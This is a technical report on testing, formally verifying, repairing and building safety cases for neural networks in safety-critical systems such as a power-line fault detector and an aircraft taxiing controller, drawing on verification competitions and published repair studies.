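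More runs reduce only the sampling error. Suppose the simulator represents a broken conductor on the ground as a constant resistance, while the real contact sparks and flickers. The network might miss one in 1,000 of the simulated faults but one in ten of the real ones. If broken conductors make up one fault in 100, more runs would bring the estimate of their contribution to the failure rate closer to 0.00001. The true contribution would be 0.001, which is enough to use up the whole target on its own.

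Estimates of rare failure rates are especially sensitive to small errors in the simulator. Suppose a failure occurs whenever sensor noise exceeds some level, the noise follows a normal distribution, and the simulated noise is about 10% too weak. If the simulator gives a failure rate of 16%, the real rate is 18%, which hardly matters. If it gives a rate of one in a million, the real rate is almost eight in a million.

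A simulator may also be unable to produce realistic input for cameras and similar sensors. For an automated braking system, *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) simulated the perception system's errors with a model and used importance sampling to estimate the probability of rare failures efficiently. The estimate's accuracy depends on the error model, which is probably least reliable in conditions with few real recordings.

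The company could check its simulator by staging some real faults, for example by dropping a conductor onto dry ground. If the network detects 29 out of 29, the company can be 95% confident that it misses at most one in ten such faults. Broken conductors make up one fault in 100, so at that limit the network would miss one in 1,000 of all faults through broken conductors alone, which is as many as the target allows. A few staged faults could expose a badly wrong simulator, but showing that it is accurate enough would take far more.

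### Proving that no failure exists in a range

Formal verification is a mathematical proof, without sampling, that a stated property holds for every input in a stated range. Many verification tools calculate limits on the activations, layer by layer. The neuron from the beginning, for example, has weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 0.2. If its first input can be anything from 1.8 to 2.2 and its second anything from 0.3 to 0.5, there are infinitely many possible inputs, but the sum is always at least 0.9 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6 and at most 1.1 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.0.

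This method is called interval arithmetic, and it never excludes an output that can really occur. If the calculated range contains only acceptable outputs, the property is proved. But the range may be much too wide. Pei and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that calculates 2x − x for an x between 0 and 1. The term 2x lies between 0 and 2 and the term x between 0 and 1, so naive interval arithmetic gives

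lowest output = 0 − 1 = −1, highest output = 2 − 0 = 2

Naive interval arithmetic treats the two terms in 2x − x as if they could vary separately, although both depend on the same x. If x lies between 0 and 1, it gives a range of −1 to 2. A tool that keeps the formulas can simplify 2x − x to x and obtain the true range, from 0 to 1. The tool can then prove that the output never falls below −0.5, which is impossible using only the wider range.

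Another remedy is to divide the input range. For x between 0 and 0.5, the naive limits are −0.5 and 1, and for x between 0.5 and 1, they are 0 and 1.5. Together they run from −0.5 to 1.5, which is narrower than before and enough to prove this property.

ReLU neurons are harder to analyze because their formula changes at zero. If a neuron's sum is z, its activation is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose z lies between −1 and 1. ReluVal, a tool that Pei and colleagues helped develop, records only that the activation lies between 0 and 1, not how it depends on z. Their later tool Neurify keeps the activation between two straight lines, here 0.5z and 0.5z + 0.5. If the next layer subtracts 0.5z from the activation, the result lies between −0.5 and 1.5 under ReluVal's limits, and between 0 and 0.5, the true range, under Neurify's. When this is still not precise enough, Neurify splits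 the problem into two cases, with z below zero and z above it.

A related tool, VeriVis, tests every image that a given change, such as rotation, can produce. There are infinitely many angles between 0 and 5 degrees, but an image has a finite number of pixels with whole-number values, so rotating it can produce only a finite number of different images. This method works for changes with few settings, but not for independent changes to thousands of measurements.

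### From aircraft advice to power flow

Researchers have tested many of these tools on ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. It uses 45 networks with 300 neurons each. Each network takes five inputs, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice, including different turns. One property might be that a network never advises "no turn needed" when the other aircraft is close and approaching head-on.

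Reluplex, which Clark Barrett helped to develop, was the first tool to check such properties on these networks. It combines a logical solver with linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. In principle, 300 neurons that can each be on or off have about 10^90 combinations. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. According to Pei and colleagues, ReluVal was on average more than 200 times as fast as Reluplex, and Neurify 5,000 times as fast. When a property holds, these tools prove that no situation in the stated range leads to the forbidden advice. Otherwise, they can narrow down where violations may occur.

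The same networks are now routine. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases, with a limit of about two minutes per case. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a violation in the other 47. Across the main part of the competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 cases. Some of its results show how the size of the network and the breadth of the property trade off:

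| Task | Weights and biases | Range of the property | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state within set limits, described by two to six numbers | 12 of 12 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Stated ranges of five inputs | 186 of 186 |
| Power flow prediction | 4,000 to 680,000 | Loads close to a chosen pattern | 68 of 69 |
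| Image classification, plain networks | 575,000 to 1.1 million | Small changes to one image | 152 of 180 |
| Image classification, small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Very small changes to one image | 123 of 200 |
| Image classification, VGG16 | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The transformers, which use the architecture behind chatbots, were harder to verify than a network about 2,000 times as large. The winner proved properties over a complete set of states only for tiny networks with a handful of inputs. For large networks, it proved that one image keeps its label under limited changes.

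The power flow networks are closest to the company's work. They predict generator settings for a given pattern of electricity demand, and the tools had to prove that the predictions never exceed limits, such as the capacity of a transmission line, by more than a set tolerance. The winning tool proved this in 62 cases and refuted it in 6. The changes in demand used in the test do not exactly follow physical laws.

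Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one verdict that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one, but most of these verdicts came from a single unfinished tool with a known bug. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although two researchers had built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

A false proof can be hard to expose. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, and the winner for 123. Nobody produced a counterexample, so all 200 counted as correct under the rules. But the team that supplied this test warns that it may not expose unsound tools, and ACT gave ten wrong verdicts elsewhere. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but real devices round numbers, so a proof may not hold on the device when an output is very close to the limit.

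### What a proof would cover on the line

The small fault detector has about 770,000 weights and biases and 2,880 inputs, similar in size to the plain image networks in the competition. The company could therefore take a recorded 5-ohm fault and try to prove that the network still trips when each measurement is off by up to 0.5%. A proof would cover every such combination of measurement errors, but only for that recording. Pei and colleagues point out that this kind of verification covers individual inputs, in the hope that the result carries over to others.

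To cover all faults up to 10 ohms, the company could put a mathematical model of the line in front of the network. The inputs would then be the fault's resistance and location. The competition included a similar arrangement for a taxiing aircraft. One network generated a camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers describing the surroundings, and a second network used that image to steer. The winner settled all 60 cases. Such a proof holds only for the images or measurements that the model generates, so an error in the model affects the proof just as simulator error affects an estimate.

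Such a proof could reduce the testing needed. Suppose the company proves that the network detects all faults up to 10 ohms, and these make up 90% of the total. The network can then miss up to one in 100 of the others and still meet the target. By the zero-failure formula, showing this takes 299 clean demands from the remaining 10% instead of 2,995 from the full range. But those 299 have to represent the faults that are hardest to simulate and whose frequencies the company knows least well.

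The written property can also be wrong. If the company proved that changes below 2% never affect the network's decision, it might have proved that the network ignores the tree that draws 6 amperes.

A correct property can still leave out the rare event. Suppose the company proves that, for resistances up to 10 ohms, the network trips whenever a current exceeds twice the heaviest load. A broken conductor on dry ground has a much higher resistance and draws far less current, so it meets neither condition. The proof would be valid even if the network missed every such fault.

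## From a found failure to a corrected network

Once a search or a staged fault has shown that the company's network misses broken conductors on dry ground, an engineer has to correct it. In a conventional relay, the engineer would find and change the rule responsible, such as the 1,200-ampere threshold. Some tools repair conventional programs automatically, by rearranging statements or tracing how values pass from one line to the next. Tian (2021), in *Detect and Repair Errors for DNN-based Software*, points out that these methods do not work on a neural network, which has no such statements or paths. The engineer can change only the weights, and changing one can affect decisions about many inputs.

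### Why there is no faulty line to correct

Take an invented detector with just two inputs, the imbalance between the three currents (u) and the drop in voltage (d). It trips when

w1 × u + w2 × d > 5

Both weights are 1 at first, and the detector misses a broken conductor. Raising either weight far enough corrects this, but causes a false trip somewhere else:

| Event | u | d | Weights 1 and 1 | Weights 1.5 and 1 | Weights 1 and 2.5 |
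|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken conductor | 3 | 1 | 4.0, missed | 5.5, trips | 5.5, trips |
| Uneven load | 3.4 | 0.5 | 3.9, no trip | 5.6, false trip | 4.65, no trip |
| Large motor starting | 1 | 2 | 3.0, no trip | 3.5, no trip | 6.0, false trip |

Changing both weights by less, to 1.2 and 1.7, gives the right decision in all three cases. But a network like the small fault detector has hundreds of thousands of weights, so only a program can search for such a combination. The program can only protect the network's decisions about events in its data. If nobody had recorded a motor starting, the weights 1 and 2.5 would have looked like a perfect repair.

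The weights may not be the real problem either. The same missed fault can have quite different causes:

| Where the cause lies | Example on the line | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The training set contains no broken conductors | Add examples and retrain |
| Design | A 50-millisecond window is too short to show the current flickering | Use a longer window |
| Training | The loss function penalises false trips so heavily that the network ignores small changes | Change the loss function and retrain |
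| Task definition | The labels say "no trip" for any fault below 10 amperes | Decide what the network should do, then relabel |

Adding broken conductors to the training data would not help much in the last case, because they would get the wrong label too.

Some of these causes are in ordinary code. *Repairing DNN Architecture* (2023) lists common mistakes such as an unsuitable loss function, a missing layer or a badly chosen learning rate. For *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), researchers collected 89 faulty network programs, reproduced the problem in 60 and repaired all 60. But the developers of those programs had noticed that something was wrong and asked for help online, whereas developers of a network that is right 99.9% of the time would have no such warning.

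### SAFE: sorting failures into groups

Diagnosis usually starts with the question of whether a failure is a one-off or belongs to a group. Researchers at the University of Luxembourg built two tools for this with IEE Sensing, an automotive supplier whose networks monitor people inside cars. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs*, describe the simpler one, SAFE, which works as follows:

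1. Collect the test images on which the network fails.
2. Run them through VGG-16, a separate network trained on everyday photographs, and keep the features it extracts. Compress these to 256 numbers per image.
3. Group images whose numbers are close together. An image with enough close neighbours becomes a core point of a cluster, and isolated images count as noise.
4. Have an engineer look at about five images from each cluster and work out what they have in common, such as a hidden eye.
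5. Take a fresh stock of unlabelled images and select those nearest to the core points.
6. Label the selected images, add them to the original training set and retrain.

The number of images to select is

test set size × selection factor × (1 − accuracy)

With 2,000 test images, a selection factor of 0.3 and an accuracy of 90%, an engineer would label 60 new images instead of all of them.

*SAFE* (Attaoui, Pastore and Briand, 2024) summarises results for six networks that detect features such as gaze direction, drowsiness and traffic signs. In the median case, engineers had to look at about 5% of the failing images. Grouping these images took 2.5 to 3.5 minutes, compared with 16 to 65 minutes for HUDD, an earlier tool that needs access to the network's neurons. Retraining improved accuracy by up to 35%.

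The researchers also checked whether the clusters included the simulator settings where they expected failures, such as angles on the border between two gaze directions. The clusters covered 92% of these settings for gaze, 80% for head position and 64% for drowsiness. These figures are better than HUDD's in each case, but they do not fit well with the researchers' conclusion that the clusters appear to capture all possible causes.

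SAFE is least suited to the rarest failures. In one example, nine images had to lie close together to form a cluster, so a kind of failure with only three examples would normally be treated as noise. The tool also leaves out new images that are unlike any failure in the test set. Attaoui and colleagues defend this by arguing that the test set represents real use. A grid company with three recordings of broken conductors that its network missed would want to look at the discarded inputs first. It would also need to replace VGG-16, which extracts features from photographs, with something that extracts them from currents and voltages.

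A cluster shows what failing images have in common, which may not be what makes them fail. If most drivers in the test set wear glasses, most failing images will show glasses too. To find the cause, engineers also need similar images that the network gets right.

### SEDE: turning a group into a readable condition

SEDE generates such images with a simulator. In *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events…*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022) first use HUDD to cluster real images on which the network fails. For each cluster, a search program then varies the simulator's settings in three rounds. The first round searches for 25 varied images that resemble the cluster. The second searches near each of these for an image that the network gets wrong, and the third searches close to each failing image for one that the network gets right.

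A rule-learning program then compares the settings of images the network got wrong with those of images it got right. It produces conditions such as "the head is turned by more than 50 degrees" or "the illumination is low". Engineers can read such a condition and estimate how often it occurs. The simulator can also generate more already labelled images that meet the condition, for use in retraining.

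Fahmy and colleagues tested SEDE on two networks that classify head position and one that locates facial landmarks such as the corners of the mouth. SEDE produced usable conditions for 26 of 31 clusters. It may have failed on one of the others because the people in it wore jewellery, which the simulator could not draw. In 25 of the 26 cases, the network was significantly less accurate on images that met the condition than on random simulated ones. For one head-position network, accuracy fell from 87% to as low as 6%.

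The three rounds of the search took about 80 hours with a simple simulator and 400 hours with a more realistic one that needed 100 seconds per image. These times appear to be per cluster, so searching the 11 clusters of the second head-position network at 400 hours each would take about half a year on one machine.

Retraining with SEDE's images worked better than the alternatives:

| Network | Accuracy before | With random extra images | With images chosen by HUDD | With SEDE's images |
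|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial landmarks | 80.1% | 77.4% | 79.9% | 86.1% |
| Head position, simple simulator | 51.7% | 44.3% | 45.8% | 56.2% |
| Head position, realistic simulator | 51.0% | 55.6% | 60.7% | 69.7% |

In two of the three cases, retraining on random images or on HUDD's images made the network worse, so adding data does not always help. The gains reported for SEDE are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers retrained each network three times and kept the version that scored best on the test set, which was also the source of the failures they had analysed. For head position, that test set was 500 pictures of one person. The experiments with both tools predate 2025, and the head-position networks use an old design, so the gains may differ for current networks.

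The grid company could get readable conditions much more easily. If the failures come from its own simulator, it already knows the settings, and a rule-learning program can compare those of missed and detected faults. Suppose the program finds the condition "resistance above 180 ohms and load above 70%", which covers 0.2% of all faults, and the network misses half of these. The misses add 0.001 to the probability of failure on demand, which is all the target allows. If the missed fault is a real recording that the simulator cannot reproduce, there will be no condition, as in the jewellery example.

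### Retraining or changing the weights directly

Direct repair tries to change only a few of a network's weights, whereas retraining can shift all of them. One such method, Arachne, uses gradients to find the weights that matter more for the failing inputs than for those the network handles correctly, then searches for better values for those weights alone. Another method, REASSURE, instead attaches a small patch network meant to act only near the failing inputs.

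You, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches*, compared 16 methods on five image classification tasks. They kept the data for repair separate from the data for the final test, which some earlier studies had not done. Their results therefore show how well a repair carries over to failures that the method has not seen:

| What the method changes | Unseen failures corrected | All test inputs newly broken |
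|---|---|---|
| The whole network, mostly by retraining | 14.82% | 1.94% |
| Selected neurons | 7.32% | 1.72% |
| Selected layers | 5.99% | 0.94% |

Repair results can be misleading because corrections are given as a percentage of the original failures, while newly broken answers are given as a percentage of all test inputs. On small photographs, I-REPAIR, a method that retrains only selected weights, corrected 19.6% of the failures and broke 7.4% of all test inputs, which the network had previously got right. The original network was wrong on about 689 of 5,000 images, so the method corrected about 135 and broke about 368. A more accurate network has fewer failures to correct and more correct answers that a repair could break.

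Apricot, which trains 20 extra networks to work out how to adjust the weights, did much better on handwritten digits. It corrected more than 70% of about 105 failures and broke about 20 correct answers, but took almost 14 hours, compared with about a minute for Arachne. On a larger network it corrected under 3% of failures, and on the largest it cut accuracy by more than 10%. Only 11 of 63 combinations of method and task corrected more than 5% of the failures without lowering accuracy. The comparison did not include SAFE. HUDD was one of the best methods at raising accuracy, but in every case it made the networks easier to fool with small changes to the image.

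These averages cover all failures in a test set, so a repair that completely corrected one rare kind of failure and nothing else would score close to zero, although it might be all the company needs. *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair* (2025) suggests that repairs carry over so poorly partly because most methods rely on correlations rather than causes.

### Repairs that break nothing

Fujitsu tried to correct a network's errors without introducing any new ones. In *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025) tried to correct errors, including those on partly hidden cars, in a network that sorts pictures of cars into seven classes. They distinguish between keeping overall accuracy at least as high as before and keeping every previously correct case correct. They tried 66 settings of the repair method. When they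 required that no case in the training or test data get worse, they could correct very few errors, sometimes one and sometimes none.

Their search scores each candidate set of weights roughly as

share of failures corrected + α × share of correct cases kept

The researchers often set α to 6 and checked 500 correct cases. If there are 20 failures to correct, each correction adds 1/20 = 0.05 to the score and each new error subtracts 6/500 = 0.012. Leaving aside the loss, which is also part of the score, one correction outweighs four new errors. Checking 1,000 correct cases halves the penalty for each new error, which probably explains why the researchers found more new errors when they did so. They also found that the search favours failures that are easy to correct or have many similar examples. Rare faults have few similar examples and may also be harder to correct, so they are at a disadvantage.

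A score for the line should weight errors differently, because one newly missed short circuit is worse than one false trip, and both matter more than a small gain in average accuracy.

### Repairing what one tool finds

Developers often retrain a network on the failing inputs a testing tool has generated. For example, retraining on DeepXplore's images gave slightly higher accuracy on digits than retraining on random or adversarial images. But a network that handles one tool's failing inputs after retraining may still fail on inputs from another tool.

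Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, tested retraining with nine networks and four sets of images. They generated failures in two ways. Gradient-based attacks make small pixel changes that raise the loss, much as DeepXplore's search raises its objective. Coverage-driven testing tries many alterations, including blurring and rotation, and uses neuron coverage to guide the search. Retraining on the failures from either method did not repair the defects found by the other.

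Retraining a network on images from a gradient-based attack can leave defects that a coverage-driven tool still finds. An earlier study attributed this to the coverage-driven tool's use of changes such as rotation, which a gradient-based attack never makes. Yang and colleagues therefore limited the coverage-driven tool to small pixel changes as well, and the defects still remained after gradient-based retraining. They also found that images that raised coverage were no more useful for retraining than those that did not.

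The grid company should therefore judge a repair with more than the tool that found the failure. If it retrains on faults from a gradient-guided search, it should also test the new network with random simulated faults and with recordings not used in the retraining.

### What developers use

In *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, Zohra and Johnson (2025) asked people who maintain networks how they deal with such problems. A sign-up survey drew 228 responses, but the preliminary results come from only four interviews, all with academic researchers, one of whom also had industry experience.

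The participants mostly debugged by hand, with print statements, logs and their own scripts, and one preferred to have ChatGPT write the code. They also used commercial tools that record and plot the course of training. These tools helped them see that something was wrong, but rarely why. One participant found that a network did badly on names from a particular ethnic group, collected more such names and retrained it. This is much the same process as SAFE's, done by hand. The participants wanted tools to suggest fixes but doubted that anyone could automate the whole job.

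Four academics cannot represent engineers at utilities, but You and colleagues cite a separate interview study which found that industry does not adopt repair methods either. The practitioners interviewed did not trust the published evaluations and feared that a repair would damage other properties of the network. The results of the 16 methods suggest that both concerns are reasonable.

### What happens to the clean record

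Suppose the network detected all 2,995 faults in a year-long trial on 300 lines, without being connected to the breakers. That is just enough to support the company's target at 95% confidence. Then a staged test shows that the network misses broken conductors, and the company retrains it. The retrained network is a new system, and it was not the one that detected those faults. Its probability of failure on demand is

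new probability = old probability − share of faults newly detected + share of faults newly missed

The clean record limits only the old probability. It contains no information about the newly missed faults.

If the company has stored the measurements, it can recover much of the evidence by replaying the 2,995 recordings through the retrained network. This is a fair regression test (a check that what used to work still works) because the course of a fault up to the trip does not depend on what the network decides. If the retrained network detects every recorded fault, the zero-failure formula applies to it directly, and the company does not have to wait another year.

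This is true only if the recordings had no influence on the new network. If the company added them to the training data, a perfect replay mainly shows that the network has learned those particular faults. Using the recordings to choose between candidate networks causes a similar problem. A network exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing the replay. If the company trains 20 such networks whose misses are unrelated, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The company should therefore set some recordings aside, choose the final version without them, and then replay them once.

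Replay is much less useful for a controller. If a new network at the waterworks set a different chlorine dose, the water measurements an hour later would differ too. The old recording shows only what happened after the old dose, so the company would need a simulator or a new trial to test the new network.

When the recordings no longer exist, the company can try to argue that the retraining changed very little. The new probability of failure can exceed the old one by at most the share of faults that the old network detected and the new one misses. Suppose the company runs both networks on 29,956 new simulated faults and finds no such case. It can then say with 95% confidence that this share is at most 0.0001. Adding this to the old limit of 0.001 gives a new limit of 0.0011, but the confidence drops to 90% because either limit could be wrong. The new limit slightly exceeds the target, so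 the old record would have needed about 3,330 clean demands instead of 2,995. The argument also holds only for faults that the simulator reproduces faithfully and in realistic proportions.

Counting the changed weights cannot replace this comparison. In the two-input detector, changing one weight caused a false trip, which changing both could avoid. The company has to repeat its proofs for the new weights, but they are easier to renew because this takes computing time rather than years of service.

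The company could also leave the old network untouched and add a separate detector for broken conductors, with the breaker opening if either one trips. Every fault that the old network detects would still open the breaker, so its record of detected faults would carry over, provided the new detector doesn't slow it down or otherwise interfere with it. The old network's record of false trips wouldn't apply to the combined system, because the new detector adds its own.

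## What a testing tool can contribute to a safety case

Suppose the company has searched for failures with a tool like DeepXplore, retrained its network on the ones it found, and searched again without finding any more. It would like to cite this in the safety case for the line. The argument would run roughly as follows:

1. The tool finds the failures that matter in operation.
2. Correcting them makes the line safer.
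3. Once the tool finds no more failures, few remain.
4. The rest of the plant contains the ones that remain.

All four statements can be true, but each depends on conditions that the tool cannot check.

### Finding the failures that matter

A search is most useful for kinds of fault that are too rare for random tests to find reliably but common enough to matter. Suppose the network always misses five unusual kinds of fault, each of which makes up one fault in 5,000. Together they cause one failure in 1,000 demands, which is all the target allows. In 1,000 random simulated faults, each kind has an 18% chance of appearing, so the company should expect to find about one of the five. A tool that varies the simulator's settings can concentrate on unusual combinations and might find all five in an afternoon.

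But the tool finds the failures that are easiest to reach from its seeds, which may not be the most frequent. A network might have two weaknesses, one that affects 1 in 200 faults and another that affects 1 in 100,000. If the search finds only the rarer weakness, correcting it leaves the probability of failure at 0.005, five times the target. Testing the network on 1,000 random faults would have had a 99% chance of revealing the more common weakness.

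The company should therefore run the random tests first, then use the tool to look for failures those tests are unlikely to find. It also has to estimate how common the conditions behind each reported failure are, because the tool does not.

### Correcting them without doing harm

Retraining the network to detect one more kind of fault rarely leaves its other detections unchanged, so to show that the line is safer, the company has to show that the network gains more detections than it loses. If the new kind makes up one in 5,000 faults, then the faults that the old network detected and the retrained one misses must make up less than one in 5,000 of all faults. Showing this with 95% confidence takes a test on about 15,000 random simulated faults in which the retrained network misses nothing that the old one detected.

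For a kind of fault that makes up one in 100,000, the comparison takes about 300,000 simulated faults. The rarer the corrected failure, the more testing the company needs to show that the correction did no harm. For very rare faults, it may be better to leave the network unchanged and record the weakness, or to add a separate detector.

A long list of corrected failures is also weaker evidence than it looks. Daniels and Tudor compare a program that runs for 10,000 hours without failing with one that fails ten times in the same time and has each defect fixed. Neither has a known defect at the end, but Daniels and Tudor would expect further failures only from the second.

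### What an empty search shows

An empty search is real evidence if the company knows how good the tool is. Suppose an engineer thinks there is an even chance that the network has a serious weakness, and that the tool would find such a weakness 80% of the time. After a search that finds nothing,

chance that a weakness remains = 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 17%

If the tool found serious weaknesses 95% of the time, the result would be just under 5%, which is a large gain in confidence from a few hours of computing.

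A testing tool's detection rate varies from one weakness to another. If the simulator does not include broken conductors that spark on dry ground, the tool cannot find weaknesses in how the system handles them, and finding none should not change anyone's confidence in the system's handling of such faults. Repeating the search adds little, because a tool that missed a weakness for this reason will miss it again.

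Defects in conventional software also tend to cluster. Daniels and Tudor cite an analysis of a numerical library in which typically 80% of the components had no defects, so a tester who finds one defect should expect others in the same component. A neural network has no such components, but similar caution seems sensible for operating conditions. If the last failure the tool found was on a 200-ohm fault under heavy load, the company should test similar conditions more densely after the repair than it did before.

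### Containing what remains

Because the backup relay covers ordinary short circuits, many of the failures a tool finds would do little harm on this line, which is a good reason not to demand a perfect network.

However, the failures left after a search include those that the simulator cannot produce, so they are not a random sample. The relay may also miss some of these, such as broken conductors on dry ground.

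Aviation regulators have disagreed about how much protection a separate channel gives. According to Daniels and Tudor, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency does not accept careful development as the only defence against a shared error that could cause a total loss of flight control. It favours software from independent teams, but its American counterpart disagrees. Daniels and Tudor are also sceptical of relying on independent teams, partly because every team works from the same requirements and would copy any mistake in them.

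### A safety case for the line

The company's top claim could be that no more than one fault in 1,000 goes undetected by both the network and the backup relay. Suppose that 99% of faults are ordinary and 1% draw little current, and that the relay misses all of the low-current ones. The company can then split the target in two. The network and relay together may miss one ordinary fault in 2,000, and the network alone may miss one low-current fault in 20:

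0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.001

By the zero-failure formula, the network must face 5,990 ordinary faults and 59 low-current faults without missing one to establish each of these limits with 95% confidence. The confidence that both limits hold is then at least 90%. If the network runs alongside the relays on 300 lines, there will be about 2,970 ordinary and 30 low-current faults a year, so reaching both counts will take about two years.

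Counting all faults together would require only 2,995 demands, or one year. But a limit on the combined count would allow a network that misses one broken conductor in ten, as long as it misses nothing else. A live conductor on the ground can kill someone, so the company has good reason to set a separate limit for broken conductors. The company would also need patrols or reports from the public to find broken conductors that neither device detected.

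| Claim | Main evidence | What a testing tool adds |
|---|---|---|
| The network and relay together miss at most one ordinary fault in 2,000 | Inspection of the relay's logic, and the trial | Faults missed by the network, for testing the relay |
| The network misses at most one low-current fault in 20 | Real or staged faults | A reason to reject an unfit network before the trial |
| Each line has at most one false trip in ten years | Running time in the trial | Healthy windows that cause a trip |
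| The company relies on the network only under tested conditions | Monitoring of the load and sensors | The conditions under which detection begins to fail |
| A new version does not bring back old failures | Recordings set aside for the purpose | Regression tests |
| The installed device behaves like the tested network | Tests on the device itself | Inputs close to the decision threshold, where rounding could change the answer |
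| The list of fault types is complete | Incident records and expert review | At most a few new combinations of known types |

A testing tool gives its strongest support for rejecting a network, which can take a hundred simulated faults rather than the thousands needed to accept one. Suppose the tool finds that the network often misses faults above 180 ohms under heavy load, and that these make up 0.4% of all faults. The company then simulates 100 random faults from this group, and the network misses 50. With 95% confidence, the network misses more than 40% of such faults, which adds at least 0.0016 to the probability of failure. If the relay misses these faults too, the safety case's top claim is false.

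The same search can help set operating limits. Zheng and colleagues recommend writing such limits into a contract that lists the assumptions about sensors, surroundings and timing, and the expected behaviour. When an assumption no longer holds, the component should report that its answer is unknown.

On the power line, this works for the load and for sensor noise, which other devices can measure, but not for fault resistance, which nobody knows before the fault occurs. Limiting the claim to faults below 180 ohms makes it more accurate, but faults above 180 ohms will still happen, and something else has to handle them.

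Operating limits also show when old evidence no longer applies. Daniels and Tudor cite the Ariane 5 rocket as a warning, because a small change from how the software was used on Ariane 4 had a catastrophic effect.

Every failure the tool finds can become a regression test if the company stores the simulator's settings and the correct answer with it. The company can also replay these faults to the backup relay. Neither use depends on how the tool found the failures.

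The tool cannot support a claim about the failure rate, because it searches for failures regardless of how rarely they occur in service. It also cannot support a claim about completeness, because it cannot find failures that the simulator leaves out.

### Why the tool needs evidence of its own

Anyone can check a failure that the tool reports by running the same fault again. A search that finds no failures is harder to check, because the cause could be a good network or a broken tool. For example, if a programmer types a minus sign where DeepXplore's update rule needs a plus, the search moves away from disagreements and will probably finish without finding any.

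Safety standards make a similar distinction. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, a tool must be qualified, meaning that there must be evidence it does its job, if it replaces or automates a required task and nobody verifies its output. IEC 61508 classifies tools by the harm their mistakes can do. A compiler needs stronger justification than a test tool because it can introduce a defect as well as fail to reveal one, whereas a test tool can only fail to reveal one.

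DeepXplore is a test tool in this sense until someone retrains a network on its output. A wrong majority label can then affect the network's weights, so the company would need to treat the tool more like a compiler or have an engineer check every label before training.

The most direct way to test the tool is to plant weaknesses and check whether it finds them. For example, the company can train copies of the network without examples of certain kinds of fault. To claim with 95% confidence that the tool finds at least 95% of weaknesses like these, the company needs 59 such copies, and the tool must find the planted weakness in every one. The figure of 59 comes from the same zero-failure formula, applied to the tool instead of the network.

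A missing range of resistances leaves a large gap that a search can find easily, but a real weakness may be much smaller. So the company should include some narrow gaps, and some that exist only when two or three conditions coincide. It should repeat at least part of this exercise whenever the tool, the simulator or the network's design changes.

### NASA's study of a taxiing aircraft

*Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, a study by He, Yu and colleagues at NASA and Boeing, applies this kind of testing to a neural network that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a runway. The network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the line, in metres, and how far its heading is off, in degrees. A simple controller turns these estimates into rudder commands, which also steer the front wheel while the aircraft is on the ground.

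The whole system ran in X-Plane, a flight simulator. A run counted as safe if the aircraft stayed within a set distance of the centre line throughout. The simulator supplied the aircraft's true position. Because the test covered the whole system, a harmless error in a single image did not count as a failure.

The researchers' tool, SYSAI, looks for the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. It works in a loop:

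1. Start with a quick statistical model, built from existing results, that predicts the largest distance for conditions not yet tried.
2. Pick the conditions that would improve the model most, with a preference for those near the predicted safety boundary.
3. Run the simulator under these conditions and update the model with the result.
4. Repeat, and finally describe the boundary with simple geometric shapes that an engineer can read.

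Concentrating tests near the boundary can greatly reduce the number needed, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose the company's network detects a fault of 10 ohms and misses one of 500 ohms. Testing at 255 ohms shows which half of the range contains the boundary, and the next test goes in the middle of that half. Ten tests narrow the boundary down to about half an ohm, whereas evenly spaced tests would take about 1,000. This method assumes a single boundary, but a neural network may have several, so a tool like SYSAI also has to explore elsewhere.

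He and colleagues report the following results:

| Condition varied | Result |
|---|---|
| Time of day, in clear weather | The success rate was high from about 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. and dropped sharply afterwards |
| Camera brightness and contrast | Wrong settings made the aircraft leave the runway, mostly to the left, and the boundary was not a straight line |
| A black square of 10 pixels, to imitate dirt on the lens | Little effect in most positions, but a drastic one near the horizon and near the front wheel |

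The researchers attribute the afternoon failures to the shadow that part of the wing casts on the runway at that time of day. The network's training images came from 9 a.m., when that shadow was absent. The success rate was also lower early in the morning, when the images were darker. In this experiment, a run counted as successful if the aircraft stayed within 40 feet of the centre line.

These findings would be useful in a safety case because they are enough to reject the network for afternoon use and they suggest limits that an operator can enforce, such as taxiing under this system only between 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. Maintenance staff can use the map of sensitive positions to see which dirt on the lens matters. He and colleagues suggest that such limits could also determine when a monitor takes over from the network.

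But afternoons are common, so random tests spread over the day would have revealed this failure quickly, and so would anyone who noticed that all the training images came from the morning. The dirt experiment demonstrates the tool better because the damage depends on a small object being in a particular place.

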